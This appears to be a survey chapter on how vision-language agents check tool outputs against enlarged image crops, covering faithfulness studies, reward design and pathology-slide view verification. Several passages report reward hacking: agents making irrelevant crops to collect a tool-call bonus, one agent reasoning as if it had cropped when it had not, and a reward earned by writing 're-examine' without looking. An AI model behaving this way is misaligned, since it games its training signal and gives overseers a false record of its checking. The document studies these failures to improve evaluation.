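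There is less evidence for invoices, bank statements and payslips. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes equations for them, for example that an invoice total should roughly equal the subtotal plus tax and fees, minus any discount. It describes these as illustrations and warns that a failed check may reflect a mistake in the document itself. Another proposal is to use format rules, which can reject a date with a thirteenth month or an account number one digit short. They would accept "83K", however, because an amount has no fixed length.

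## Checking a tool's output against an enlarged crop of the original image

A printed total can reveal a misread number, but most claims about an image can't be checked with arithmetic. Checking whether a door handle is white or whether a green shape is a statue requires looking at the image again. When the detail is small, the usual method is to crop the relevant region from the original image, enlarge it and compare it with the claim.

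### One claim, one crop

The check has six steps:

1. Take a single claim from the tool output, such as a caption's statement that the number on a race car is 3.
2. Find the region the claim is about. A detector supplies a box, but with a caption the agent has to find the car itself.
3. Cut out that region, with some of its surroundings, from the full-resolution original.
4. Enlarge it.
5. Answer a neutral question from the crop, such as "What number is on the car?" rather than "Is the number 3?"
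6. Compare the answer with the claim.

*ZoomGain* (2026) uses this check to filter automatically generated answers to questions about images. Two vision-language models each answer the question ten times from the crop, and a proposed answer is kept only if each model matches it at least six times. In two examples from the paper, one caption gave a race car's number as 3 when it was 8, and another described a white door handle as silver. Both models answered correctly all ten times in each case, so the filter rejected both captions. The two examples don't show how often the check succeeds.

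Using two models makes it harder for a false answer to pass by luck. A model that is equally likely to give the right answer or a false one has about a 38% chance of giving the false one in at least six of ten tries. The chance that two such models both do so is about 14% if their errors are independent. The filter also discards questions that models can answer without any image. A crop that seems to confirm an answer is weak evidence if the model would have guessed that answer anyway.

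The neutral question in step 5 matters because a false claim normally stays in the agent's context while it looks at the crop. A separate call with only the crop and the question keeps the claim out of the context.

The check works better for false detections than for missed ones, because a detector gives a location only for the objects it reports. If it misses a statue, the agent doesn't know where to crop and has to search the whole image again.

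### Why the crop must come from the original

Suppose a program shrinks a photograph from 8,000 by 6,000 pixels to 1,000 by 750 before the model receives it. This divides every length by eight, so letters 24 pixels high become 3 pixels high. A capital E needs at least five rows of pixels, three for its horizontal bars and two for the gaps between them, so at this size the bars run together.

Cropping the reduced copy and enlarging it eightfold makes the letters 24 pixels high again but does not recover the lost detail. A letter that filled a square of 576 pixels in the original fills only 9 in the reduced copy, and the program calculates the enlarged letter from those 9 values. If a 3 and an 8 shrink to the same 9 values, they will also look the same after enlargement.

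To recover the detail, the agent has to convert its coordinates to those of the original image and crop from there. A region that runs from pixel 400 to pixel 525 across the reduced copy runs from 3,200 to 4,200 across the original. That crop is 1,000 pixels wide, so the model can receive it at full size, with the letters still at 24 pixels. If the original is blurred, as in many of the failed runs that Su and colleagues examined, enlarging it doesn't help.

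A larger crop keeps more context but less detail. If the agent cuts out half the width of the photograph, the program has to shrink the crop from 4,000 pixels wide to 1,000, and the letters end up 6 pixels high. A tight crop keeps the letters sharp but loses what surrounds them. It can show a white door handle without showing which car it belongs to, or a green statue without showing whether it stands to the left of a white one.

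*MHVF* (2026), a method for finding buttons and other elements in screenshots, sets the size of the crop with a simple rule:

crop width = the larger of β × box width and ρ × image width

The height follows the same rule. β sets how much context surrounds the box, and ρ prevents the crop from becoming too small. With β = 3 and ρ = 0.1, a box 40 pixels wide in an image 8,000 pixels wide would get a crop 800 pixels wide.

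The method sets the magnification separately, by choosing how many pixels the enlarged view should have:

pixels in the view = (κ × *s*)² × crop width × crop height

Here *s* is the scale at which the model sees the whole image (1/8 in the photograph above), and κ is the magnification relative to that view. At κ = 8 the crop appears at its original size, and any higher value adds pixels but no detail. Because an enlarged view can still contain several similar elements, the method then checks the chosen element against the instruction.

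### Separate tools for looking and confirming

EviRover is an agent trained to inspect an image in several steps before it marks an object, outlines it or counts. Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *EviRover*, built it from Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model. It has ten tools, including web search, and three of them serve to inspect regions of the image:

- `crop` enlarges a region so that the agent can examine a detail.
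- `verify_part` enlarges the region inside a proposed box so that the agent can confirm that the target is there, is complete and fits the box tightly.
- `verify` draws the proposed box on the full original image so that the agent can check its position and size.

The first two tools return the same kind of picture and differ only in purpose. The instructions reserve `verify` for questions that a crop can't answer, such as "whether the candidate box is on the correct object instance". The rectangle that `verify` draws has no label, so the picture doesn't repeat the name of the object the agent is looking for.

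Checking an enlarged view and checking the full image catch different errors. In the statue run, an enlarged view of the box would probably have shown the bush. If the detector had instead marked a real statue that was not the one in the question, the enlarged view might have looked right, and only the full image would have shown the mistake.

Fan and colleagues trained EviRover first on about 5,000 worked examples from larger models, then on about 12,000 questions with reinforcement learning. The reward for marking an object is the overlap between the agent's box and the correct one, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. The agent gets no separate reward for checking a tool's output.

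To test it, they built EviLens, a set of 688 hand-verified tasks. In 140 of them, the agent has to find a named object that is tiny or hidden among clutter. These objects often cover less than 0.1% of the image. In the 8,000-pixel photograph, 0.1% is a square about 219 pixels wide, which shrinks to 27 pixels in the reduced copy. The table gives results for these 140 tasks.

| Model | Average overlap | Boxes with at least 50% overlap |
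|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, before training | 27.6% | 25.1% |
| Same, after worked examples | 36.9% | 37.1% |
| EviRover, after reinforcement learning | 44.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.8% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37.3% | 42.1% |

EviRover's lead over Gemini 3.5 Flash is about 11 boxes, and half of EviRover's boxes miss the 50% mark. It improved on the original model by an average of 30 points across all five kinds of task, but much of that gain probably comes from web search, because many of the other tasks require the agent to identify a person or character. The results table doesn't show which other models had access to the tools.

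These figures do not show how much `verify` and `verify_part` contribute, because Fan and colleagues compare the training stages but report no results for EviRover without those tools. The improvement may come mainly from using `crop` to find the target. EviRover also mostly checks boxes that it proposed itself, since its toolset has no captioner, OCR or general object detector. The main exception is a segmentation tool, whose outlines the agent can view over the image and correct.

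### Crops that miss the target

A crop check corrects a false tool output only if three things go right:

P(check corrects the error) = P(crop shows the relevant detail) × P(model reads it correctly) × P(model follows its own reading over the tool's claim)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. If they were 80%, 90% and 70%, the check would correct only about half of the errors.

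The first step, cropping, can fail without any sign. In a run that Zhou and colleagues print, the agent tried to read the text on a spray can, but its crop missed the can and OCR read a date, 1 October 1982, from another object. The text was well formed, so nothing in it showed the mistake. The agent moved the crop further along the shelf and tried again.

In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how often agents that answered correctly had also cropped to an object from the question. They gave each crop and the question to GPT-4o, which judged whether any such object was clearly visible. A run counted as faithful if at least one of its crops passed. On V\* Bench, only 57% of the correct answers from DeepEyes, an open agent trained to crop images, were faithful, compared with 43% for Pixel-Reasoner, a similar agent.

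The table shows the share of all questions each agent answered correctly, then the share it answered correctly with a faithful crop. HR-Bench is a set of questions about images roughly 4,000 (4K) and 8,000 (8K) pixels wide.

| Agent | V\* Bench | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 84.8% / 49.7% | 73.1% / 24.7% | 69.1% / 6.7% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 79.6% / 34.1% | 70.1% / 20.1% | 68.5% / 7.6% |
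| Thyme | 82.7% / 7.0% | 76.8% / 1.0% | 71.2% / 1.2% |
| CodeV | 84.8% / 68.0% | 76.1% / 33.5% | 71.3% / 13.3% |

Thyme's figures are so low because it called a tool in fewer than 10% of its runs. It often reasoned as if it had made a crop when it hadn't. On the 8K images, even CodeV, which Hou and colleagues trained to crop faithfully, made a relevant crop for only about 19% of the questions it answered correctly. The judge, GPT-4o, may account for part of this decline, because its instructions require the object to be clearly visible and it can overlook a tiny object in a crop. The test is lenient on questions that compare two objects, because a crop of either one is enough.

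Hou and colleagues suggest that the agents often guess from cues such as the answer options. But each agent also receives the full image, so it may have read the answer there and made a careless crop afterwards. The answer would then rest on visual evidence, but not on the crop that the agent appears to cite. In either case, a crop in the record of a run does not show that the agent checked anything.

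During CodeV's training, a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, scored each tool output on whether it provided useful evidence for the question. This judge received the question and the output but not CodeV's reasoning or code. It was instructed to reject very large or cluttered crops, which would otherwise be an easy way to include the target. The score counted towards the reward, but with less weight than the correctness of the answer.

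This raised the average on perception tests to 69.7%, from 67.5% for a version rewarded only for correct answers. CodeV's gain in faithfulness over the other agents was much larger, but Hou and colleagues trained it on nearly the same criterion they used to measure faithfulness.

A relevant crop can still have little influence on the answer. Covering up every image that the tools returned on V\* Bench changed CodeV's written reasoning in 85.9% of runs, but changed its final answer in only 9.6%. The answer changed in 2.1% of runs for Pixel-Reasoner and 5.2% for DeepEyes. CodeV often switched to another line of reasoning and reached the same answer without the crop.

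### Crops made for the reward

One cause of useless crops is a training reward for the tool call itself. DeepEyes, for example, received a bonus whenever it called a tool and answered correctly, even if the crop showed nothing relevant. A model trained this way can get the bonus by making an irrelevant crop and basing its answer on other information.

*FaithEyes* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses a second copy of the same model to judge every crop. This copy receives the question and the crop but not the main agent's reasoning, and it returns a verdict of helpful or unhelpful with a short explanation. If it judges the crop helpful, the main agent receives both the crop and the verdict. If not, the program discards the crop and returns only the verdict, so that the main agent can try another region or go back to the full image.

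The same verdicts set the tool reward during training:

tool reward = 1 − (failed calls + unhelpful calls) ÷ all calls

If one of a run's four tool calls crashes and another misses the target, the run gets a tool reward of 0.5. With a weight of 0.2, this adds 0.1 to the total reward, while a correct answer adds 1. The tool reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. When Wang and colleagues made it depend on correctness, up to 18% of the tool calls failed during training, and the model eventually stopped using tools.

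The FaithEyes study measured faithfulness on runs that ended in a correct answer and contained at least one crop. A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged whether any of the crops helped. The table shows the effect of removing parts of the method from a version built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. This comparison kept the crops that FaithEyes would normally discard. Accuracy is the average for V\* Bench and the two versions of HR-Bench.

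| Version | Accuracy | Faithful runs, V\* Bench | Faithful runs, HR-Bench 4K | Faithful runs, HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 79.4% | 86.7% | 76.2% | 53.1% |
| Verdict not shown to the agent | 77.8% | 78.8% | 57.0% | 15.7% |
| Reward not based on verdicts | 78.1% | 75.5% | 40.8% | 9.8% |
| Neither | 76.1% | 72.2% | 33.5% | 4.6% |

On the 8K images, the full method raised the share of faithful runs from under 5% to over 50%, but average accuracy rose by only 3.3 points. Most of the correct answers evidently did not need a relevant crop. FaithEyes also used less than half as many tokens per question as CodeV on HR-Bench 8K (14,269 compared with 31,088). Each verdict takes about 1,500 tokens, but FaithEyes averages fewer than one tool call per question and does not carry useless images forward.

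The judge's training is a weak point. For its worked examples, the researchers assumed that the crop in a one-call run was helpful, and that in a two-call run the first crop was unhelpful and the second helpful. They gave a larger model these verdicts and asked it to write an explanation for each without mentioning that it had been given the answer. If the first of two crops was useful, the judge was trained on a false explanation of why it was unhelpful.

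The judge also has a more basic limit, since it decides whether a crop shows the relevant object, not whether the agent reads it correctly. A sharp crop of the race car would count as helpful even if the agent then read the 8 as a 3. The verdict also adds text to the context, and it comes from a model with the same weaknesses as the agent. Switching the judge to Qwen3-VL-235B raised faithfulness on the 8K images to 56.2%, but raised average accuracy by only 0.3 points.

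### Training a model to need the crop

DeepEyes often answers before it crops the image, then uses the crop only to confirm that answer. *Learning to Focus and Precise Cropping* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which it mistook a sign for a telephone booth and gave the same answer after zooming in.

One study tested how much the crop matters by replacing it with either random noise or a perfect crop of the correct region. It also varied the size of the full image, measured in visual tokens. The table gives accuracy on HR-Bench 8K for DeepEyes and CoF, another agent that crops images.

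| Agent | Limit on the full image | Agent's own crop | Noise | Perfect crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 16,384 tokens | 68.0% | 68.5% | 69.5% |
| DeepEyes | 1,024 tokens | 63.5% | 59.5% | 64.5% |
| CoF | 16,384 tokens | 70.0% | 68.5% | 70.0% |
| CoF | 1,024 tokens | 60.5% | 55.0% | 65.5% |

With the large image, replacing the crop with noise made almost no difference. The pixel counts suggest that the large image already contained most of the crop's detail. In Qwen2.5-VL, the model from which DeepEyes was built, a token covers 28 by 28 pixels, so 16,384 tokens hold about 12.8 million pixels. At that size, a photograph of 8,000 by 6,000 pixels shrinks by a factor of only about 1.9, and letters 24 pixels high are still about 12 pixels high. With 1,024 tokens, the factor is about 7.7 and the letters shrink to about 3 pixels, so the crop contains much more that the full image lacks.

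Zhao and colleagues argue that earlier agents never learned to use crops because the full image in training was as sharp as the crop. To create an information gap between the two, they shrink the full image for each training question step by step until the model's answer changes. The model then trains with that reduced image, but its crops come from the full-resolution original. It can still see roughly where to look, but it often needs the crop to answer.

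This also teaches the model to crop too generously, because a larger crop contains more of the missing detail. On questions about object attributes in V\* Bench, its crops overlapped the correct regions by 25.7%, compared with 39.1% after conventional training. The researchers therefore added a second training stage, using 256 images in which they had marked the relevant regions by hand. They drew nested boxes, for example a small one around the words on a school sign and a larger one around the whole sign, so that the model could include some context without a penalty. The model earns the overlap reward only if its crop covers more than 90% of the smallest box, but it can earn a smaller reward for a crop that misses but comes close. After this stage, the overlap recovered to 37.4%.

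The table shows the effect on accuracy, with the full image limited to 1,024 tokens.

| Training | V\* Bench | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 72.3% | 67.9% | 61.0% |
| With the information gap | 78.0% | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| With the second stage as well | 80.6% | 75.3% | 72.1% |

The model also came to depend on its crops. On HR-Bench 8K, the difference in accuracy between a perfect crop and noise grew from 4.5 points with conventional training to 18.5 points with the information gap. Such a model can use its crops to correct an initial misreading of the image, but a wrong crop also hurts its accuracy more.

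The method is fast because it uses a smaller image. It took 2.8 seconds per question on HR-Bench 8K, while DeepEyes, which used the larger image, took 12.4 seconds and scored 69.5%. The new model's accuracy rose to 75.4% when it also received the larger image, so even a model trained to use crops benefits from a sharper view of the whole image.

### Scores in 2026

Recent models do well on the older high-resolution tests even without tools. In July 2026, Wang and colleagues reported the scores below for Qwen3-VL-8B and two systems based on it. One of these, BEE, replaces explicit tool calls with processing inside the model.

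| System | V\* Bench | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B without tools | 86.4% | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| BEE | 90.6% | 80.2% | 76.8% |
| FaithEyes | 89.9% | 83.2% | 78.5% |

FaithEyes gained about 4 points on each test, but its score on MathVision, a set of math problems with figures, fell from 53.9% to 46.1%. The researchers suggest that the training data did not suit that test. On V\* Bench, all three systems score below the 92.1% that Sarch and colleagues report for Sonnet 5 with a zoom tool.

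Tools appear far more useful in *MuSEAgent* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, March 2026). The researchers gave Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger open model, 13 tools, including OCR, object localisation, zooming and cropping. In a further version, the agent could also retrieve advice drawn from its earlier runs. The researchers built this advice from runs on half of each test and measured accuracy on the other half.

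| Test | Questions | No tools | Tools | Tools and retrieved advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\* Bench | 96 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 82.3% |
| HR-Bench | 100 | 61.0% | 75.0% | 78.0% |
| ZoomBench | 311 | 39.2% | 59.8% | 67.2% |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite | 960 | 38.3% | 47.8% | 51.6% |

Tools add 28 points on V\* Bench, but the starting score is surprisingly low. In the same study, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 39.6% without tools, close to the 36% expected from guessing, although the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B scored 86.4% in the FaithEyes comparison. The models in the March study may have received much smaller copies of the images, which could explain the low score. A benchmark score is therefore weak evidence of the value of cropping unless the size of the full image is also reported. The study also doesn't separate the effect of cropping from that of the other tools.

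### A direct test is missing

None of these results shows how often checking a crop corrects a false tool output. A literature search found no experiment that gave the same agent the same faulty output with and without a crop check. Liu and colleagues came close by keeping a false detector report constant, but they varied an instruction to distrust the tool and gave the model no crop.

Cheng, Goel and Bilen (2026), in *Think, Look, and Revise*, train models to handle incorrect tool outputs. In their opening example, the question is about a dark cave photograph on a wall, but the detector marks a different photograph. Their system, ReVISE, learns to notice the mismatch, send the detector a more specific query and check the new result. Its training examples also include correct outputs that the model confirms, and failed ones that it ignores, relying instead on its own view of the image. Zooming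 is one of its four tools, along with object detection, edge detection and depth estimation.

Across nine benchmarks, the version with 3 billion parameters averaged 67.9%, compared with 66.8% for ReVPT, an earlier tool-using model of the same size. On one set of counting questions, it scored 75.8% and ReVPT scored 70.4%. But the two models differ in their training examples and rewards, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of checking in general or of checking with a crop.

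One of the rewards also has a loophole. The model gains a point if it writes "re-examine" and answers correctly, and loses one if it writes the word and answers wrongly. It can earn the point by writing the word whenever it is already confident, without looking at anything.

A direct test would give an agent the same question and tool output under three conditions: no crop, an enlarged crop of the disputed region, and an equally large crop of an unrelated region. The unrelated crop would show whether the extra step alone makes the agent reconsider. Some tool outputs would have to be correct, because a check can also lead the agent to reject correct outputs.

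When a tool is usually right, checking its output against an enlarged crop could cause more mistakes than it prevents, because the agent may reject true reports. Suppose a detector makes 1,000 reports, of which 100 are false, and the agent normally accepts all of the true reports and 60 of the false ones. A crop check that halves the accepted errors prevents 30 mistakes. If it also leads the agent to reject 5% of the 900 true reports, it introduces 45 new ones.

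## When the enlarged view itself is wrong: pathology slides

A crop check works only if the crop shows the place the agent asked for. If the cropping program returns a different place, the agent may compare a claim with the wrong part of the image and not notice. This risk matters most in pathology, where agents can see the details of a tissue scan only through crops.

### Scans too large to view at once

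A whole-slide image is a scan of a thin, stained slice of tissue on a glass slide. According to *Decoding (digital) histopathology* (Dammak, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), the scan of one large sample can exceed 100,000 by 100,000 pixels and 10 gigabytes. The file stores the same tissue at several resolutions, much like a digital map, so a program can fetch a small region at the magnification it needs.

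In *Navigating Gigapixel Pathology Images with Large Multimodal Models*, Buckley, Weihrauch and colleagues (2025) let general vision-language models explore these scans. The model first receives an overview about 1,000 pixels wide, with guide lines to help it give coordinates. It selects a region by giving its position, width and height. A program cuts out that region and adds it to the context, and the model then selects another. Accuracy was highest when the model had 20 steps. With GPT-5, the method correctly answered 57.0% of four-option questions written by pathologists.

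The overview can't replace the enlarged views. If a slide is 100,000 pixels wide and each pixel covers 0.25 micrometres, each pixel of a 1,000-pixel-wide overview covers 25 micrometres, which is wider than most cells. Pathologists also need more than one magnification. In a test from *Agentic Visual Reasoning in Whole-Slide Pathology Images via Active Perception* (2026), they were right 82.9% of the time when they saw a sequence of views at several magnifications, and 62.3% to 69.7% of the time when they saw only the views at one magnification. Part of that gap may come from seeing fewer images.

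### A valid request that returns the wrong tissue

OpenSlide, a software library for reading these files, takes a region's location in full-resolution pixels, even when a program asks for a lower-resolution copy. A program can easily pass it the lower-resolution coordinates by mistake. Suppose an agent needs the tissue at (40,000, 24,000). On a copy reduced by a factor of four, that tissue is at (10,000, 6,000). If the program passes on those smaller numbers, the library returns the tissue at (10,000, 6,000) on the full-resolution scan. That is about 8.5 millimetres from the right place at 0.243 micrometres per pixel, the full resolution of one slide described in *Context-guided segmentation for histopathologic cancer segmentation*.

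The library returns no error because the request was valid. The agent receives a sharp picture of real tissue with the same stain and often similar structures, and nothing in the picture shows where it came from. The agent might describe the cells correctly and still attribute them to the wrong part of the slide. Enlarging the region again would repeat the mistake.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Can an Agent Trust Its Own Zoom?* that mismatched views may come from coordinate errors of this kind or from images stored with the wrong location data. They built a test set, PyraFault, and a program, ZoomTrace, that checks where a view came from. Because they introduced the faults themselves, their results don't show how often such faults occur in practice.

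### How ZoomTrace locates a view

PyraFault contains 3.06 million examples from 2,200 cancer cases, with tissue from the lung, brain, bladder and uterus. Each example has an enlarged view, a less magnified picture of the surrounding tissue, and a claimed location for the view within that picture. The enlarged view covers a square 256 micrometres wide, and the picture covers an area 16 times as wide, about 4.1 millimetres. In a faulty example, the claimed location stays the same but the enlarged view's pixels come from somewhere else. Some views are also slightly rotated or rescaled, which does not count as a fault.

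ZoomTrace works in five steps:

1. It shrinks the view from 512 to 128 pixels a side, so that it has the same scale as the surroundings.
2. It compares the view with 961 overlapping windows of the surroundings, using an image model called UNI, and keeps the ten most similar.
3. It matches individual points in the view with points in each of the ten windows. A window's score is the share of matched points that fit a single geometric transformation, and the highest-scoring window gives the estimated location.
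4. It calculates how clearly that window beat its rivals.
5. It compares the estimated location with the claimed one.

The fourth step uses this formula:

reliability = 1 − (score of the best rival that does not overlap the winner ÷ score of the winner)

If the winner scores 0.8 and its best rival 0.2, the reliability is 0.75. If the rival scores 0.7, the reliability is only about 0.13, because the view could have come from either place. Overlapping windows don't count as rivals, since they may show the same tissue.

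If the reliability is below a threshold, the verdict is "cannot tell". Otherwise, the verdict is "match" if the two locations are within about 0.39 view widths (100 micrometres), and "mismatch" if they are further apart. The claimed location is used only at the end, so it can't bias the search.

A simpler method compares the view only with the claimed location. It needs one round of point matching instead of ten and separated true from false claims about as well, with an AUROC of 0.990 versus 0.987 for ZoomTrace. But it can't find where a misplaced view came from. It also gave a perfect score to 1.44% of the false claims used for calibration, so no usable threshold could keep false matches below the researchers' 1% limit.

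### Seven kinds of fault

The table shows ZoomTrace's verdicts on 503,320 test examples, with the threshold set to meet that 1% limit. Each row covers the same number of examples.

| Where the view really came from | Match | Mismatch | Cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claimed location | 67.3% | 0.0% | 32.7% |
| A spot 0.25 to 6 view widths away | 6.0% | 61.8% | 32.2% |
| A random place in the surroundings | 0.0% | 67.5% | 32.5% |
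| A similar-looking place in the surroundings | 0.0% | 67.4% | 32.6% |
| Elsewhere on the slide | 0.0% | 1.2% | 98.8% |
| A similar-looking place elsewhere on the slide | 0.3% | 0.9% | 98.8% |
| Another slide | 0.0% | 1.9% | 98.1% |
| A similar-looking place on another slide | 0.0% | 0.8% | 99.2% |

ZoomTrace almost never confirmed a false location, except when the view had shifted by less than the tolerance. But it detected most faults only when the view's true source was in the surroundings. A view from another slide has no true location there, so usually no window stands out and the verdict is "cannot tell". The coordinate mistake described above would get the same verdict, because it moves the view 8.5 millimetres and the surroundings are only 4.1 millimetres wide.

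Vision-language models did far worse than ZoomTrace at locating a view. On 2,000 of the examples, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had an AUROC of 0.55 with a reference grid, compared with 0.99 for ZoomTrace, and five open models were close to 0.50, the level of guessing. In *MedObvious* (2026), which tests whether models notice a wrongly oriented or mismatched medical image, the best model averaged 63.2%. An agent is therefore unlikely to catch a misplaced view just by looking at it.

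### Three agents on one tool server

Wang and colleagues then placed ZoomTrace between the program that cuts out views and the agents that receive them. It withheld every view it labeled "mismatch" and delivered the rest, including those labeled "cannot tell". They connected three agent programs to the same tool server: Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, and DeepSeek Harness. Each agent worked through the same episodes with clean views, with corrupted views, and with corrupted views screened by ZoomTrace at two thresholds. This gave 78 paired episodes for Claude Code, 79 for Codex and 106 for DeepSeek Harness.

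The first threshold, about 0.5, comes from the benchmark and was chosen to limit false matches. The second is zero, chosen so that ZoomTrace would withhold no more than 1% of clean views. Since reliability can't be negative, at the second threshold ZoomTrace never gives the verdict "cannot tell" and withholds every view that it locates too far from the claimed place.

A silent failure is an episode in which the agent receives a corrupted view and answers without objecting or requesting the location again. Accuracy covers only episodes in which the agent gave a final verdict.

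| Agent | Screening | Corrupted view delivered | Silent failure | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | None | 100% | 76.9% | 52.1% |
| Claude Code | Threshold 0.5 | 93.6% | 66.7% | 57.9% |
| Claude Code | Threshold 0 | 53.8% | 42.3% | 75.6% |
| Codex | None | 100% | 78.5% | 98.7% |
| Codex | Threshold 0.5 | 93.7% | 73.4% | 98.7% |
| Codex | Threshold 0 | 51.9% | 39.2% | 98.7% |
| DeepSeek Harness | None | 100% | 48.1% | 75.5% |
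| DeepSeek Harness | Threshold 0.5 | 97.2% | 44.3% | 68.9% |
| DeepSeek Harness | Threshold 0 | 45.3% | 17.9% | 82.9% |

With clean views, accuracy was 98.7% for Claude Code and Codex and 91.5% for DeepSeek Harness.

At a threshold of zero, screening roughly halved the number of episodes in which a corrupted view reached the agent. Silent failures fell mainly for that reason, not because the agents got better at catching the corrupted views they received. When a corrupted view reached Claude Code, the agent failed silently 77% of the time without screening and 79% with it. For Codex, the figures were 78% and 76%. DeepSeek Harness objected or asked again more often than the other two in both conditions.

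The effect on accuracy varied much more. Claude Code clearly benefited from the zero threshold, which corrected 19 of its verdicts and made 3 wrong. For DeepSeek Harness, 20 verdicts became right and 12 became wrong, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.22). Its drop in accuracy at the higher threshold amounts to about seven episodes, which may also be chance. Accuracy also excludes episodes in which an agent gives no verdict because a view was withheld, which could make screening look better than it is.

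Codex had nothing to gain because corrupted views did not lower its accuracy. It rarely objected to them, so it may have relied on other views or on the overview. Similarly, CodeV usually gave the same answer when researchers covered up its crops. A silent failure therefore does not always lead to a wrong answer. Other tasks depend more on the right view. In *VisualNeedle* (2026), a test of searching crowded images, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower when random crops replaced the ones they had requested, but still higher than without tools.

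*MedVIGIL* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "silent failure" differently, to mean accepting a false premise in a question about a medical image. The 16 models tested did so in 22.0% to 62.8% of cases, and a radiologist did so in 5.8%. These rates are not comparable with those for misplaced views, because a false premise contradicts the image the model sees, while a misplaced view may look normal.

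### Blocking bad views and withholding good ones

The higher threshold offers less protection in the tool server, even though it requires stronger evidence for a decision, because ZoomTrace delivers any view it leaves undecided. Withholding the undecided views too would stop nearly all the views from other slides but, by the benchmark figures, also a third of the good ones.

The zero threshold withheld only 0.9% of clean views in calibration, but even that can be too many if faults are rare. If 10 of 10,000 views were corrupted, ZoomTrace would withhold about 90 good views to stop at most 10 bad ones. Requesting the same view again wouldn't help, since the result would be the same. In the agent test, every unscreened episode contained a corrupted view, so its accuracy figures show the benefit of screening under the most favorable conditions.

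Detection was also weaker in the agent tests than on the benchmark. When ZoomTrace decided every benchmark example, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on true and false claims) was 98%. With the zero threshold, corrupted views still reached the agents in about half of the episodes. The mix of faults may have been harder, or an episode may have counted even if ZoomTrace missed only one of several views. Wang and colleagues also tried the higher threshold with *PathAgent* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025), a system built for pathology. ZoomTrace withheld 12 of 31 slightly shifted views, 2 of 31 from other slides and none of the 31 from elsewhere in the surroundings. It had caught that last fault two thirds of the time on the benchmark. PathAgent's answers did not change in any condition. It chooses where to look from features computed in advance, so substituting pixels had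 limited influence on it.

### Slides from another collection

ZoomTrace worked poorly on CAMELYON16, a separate collection of slides. It placed 39.9% of clean views more than one view width from their true location, compared with 0.9% on the original slides, mostly because the ten windows it kept often did not include the right one. With the original tolerance and a threshold of zero, it would have withheld at least 39.9% of the clean CAMELYON16 views.

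Recalibration didn't solve the problem. The tolerance needed to accept 99% of clean views on these slides was 13.7 view widths. The surroundings are only 16 wide, so a "match" could be almost anywhere in the picture. Keeping false matches rare then required such a high reliability threshold that ZoomTrace returned "cannot tell" for all but 1.3% of the views. Comparing 50 windows instead of ten improved its location estimates, but it still returned "cannot tell" for about 99% of the views, and each search took 0.54 seconds instead of 0.15.

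### The right pixels, read wrongly

ZoomTrace verifies only where the pixels in the enlarged view come from, and it does this by comparing the view with a picture of its surroundings that it assumes is correct. If a program took both pictures from the wrong patient's slide, they would match and ZoomTrace would miss the error.

A verified location may also not be a useful place to look. In *EviPathBench* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models searched breast-cancer slides for tumour tissue. The regions they selected included 52.2% of the tumour areas at low magnification but only 2.0% at high magnification, partly because the test let a model keep at most 36 small regions per slide at high magnification. But when models had a description of what to find, their boxes still overlapped the pathologists' by less than 9% on average, worse than a simple rule based on the centre of the search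 area.

Finally, a model can misread a view that shows the right place. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) digitally removed the lesion from 219 images and asked nine commercial models whether it was there (*Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*). The models still reported the lesion in 41.1% to 61.6% of answers, depending on the model. On images that had never contained a lesion, they reported one in 9.0% to 30.9% of cases.

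## Instructions, training and outside checks that decide when a tool is believed

When a tool's output conflicts with the model's own view of an image, the agent has to follow one or the other. Developers can write a rule in advance, train the model to judge each output, or have a separate program decide. These methods mostly deal with outputs that already exist, unlike the classifier that Liu and colleagues tested, which acts before a tool runs.

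### Written rules

*RewardHarness* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a vision-language model uses tools and written guidelines, called skills, to judge which edited version of a photograph best follows a user's request. A second model, based on Claude, compares these judgments with human preferences and revises the tools and skills over many rounds.

By the tenth round, the Claude model had written a skill to prevent three recurring mistakes: seeing a normal image as completely black, guessing at text, and misjudging small details. The skill required a tool call in each case and ended with the rule "Tool results override your internal perception."

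The rule is sensible for black images, because the model's mistake is known and the tool only has to answer a simple question. But each tool is a second call to a vision-language model, with a narrower question and more specialised instructions, so it is not an independent check. If both calls misread a word in the same way, the tool seems to confirm the mistake. If only the tool misreads it, the rule makes the judge discard a correct reading. In the propagation formula, the rule pushes the acceptance rate for wrong outputs towards one.

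Whether such a rule helps depends on which is right more often when the model and the tool disagree. Suppose they disagree on 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions. If the tool is right on 15 of the 20, following it gives ten more right answers than following the model. If the tool is right on only 6, following it gives eight fewer. A tool that is right 90% of the time can still be wrong in most disagreements, so its overall accuracy isn't enough to show whether the rule will help.

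In round 60, the system merged the skill containing the rule into a broader one that required the use of tools. Neither skill is in the final library from round 69, which has three skills and four tools. One of those skills has the judge describe each image objectively before evaluating it, and the tools still include ones for reading text and answering targeted questions.

Accuracy on the validation examples was 52.5% before the system pruned its library and 62.5% at the end. This gain is weak evidence about the override rule's effect, because the pruning changed many things at once. The validation set also had only about 30 examples, and the system used it repeatedly to decide which changes to keep. On separate benchmarks, the final library raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average accuracy from 30.3% to 45.7%, but Zhang and colleagues did not test the rule by itself.

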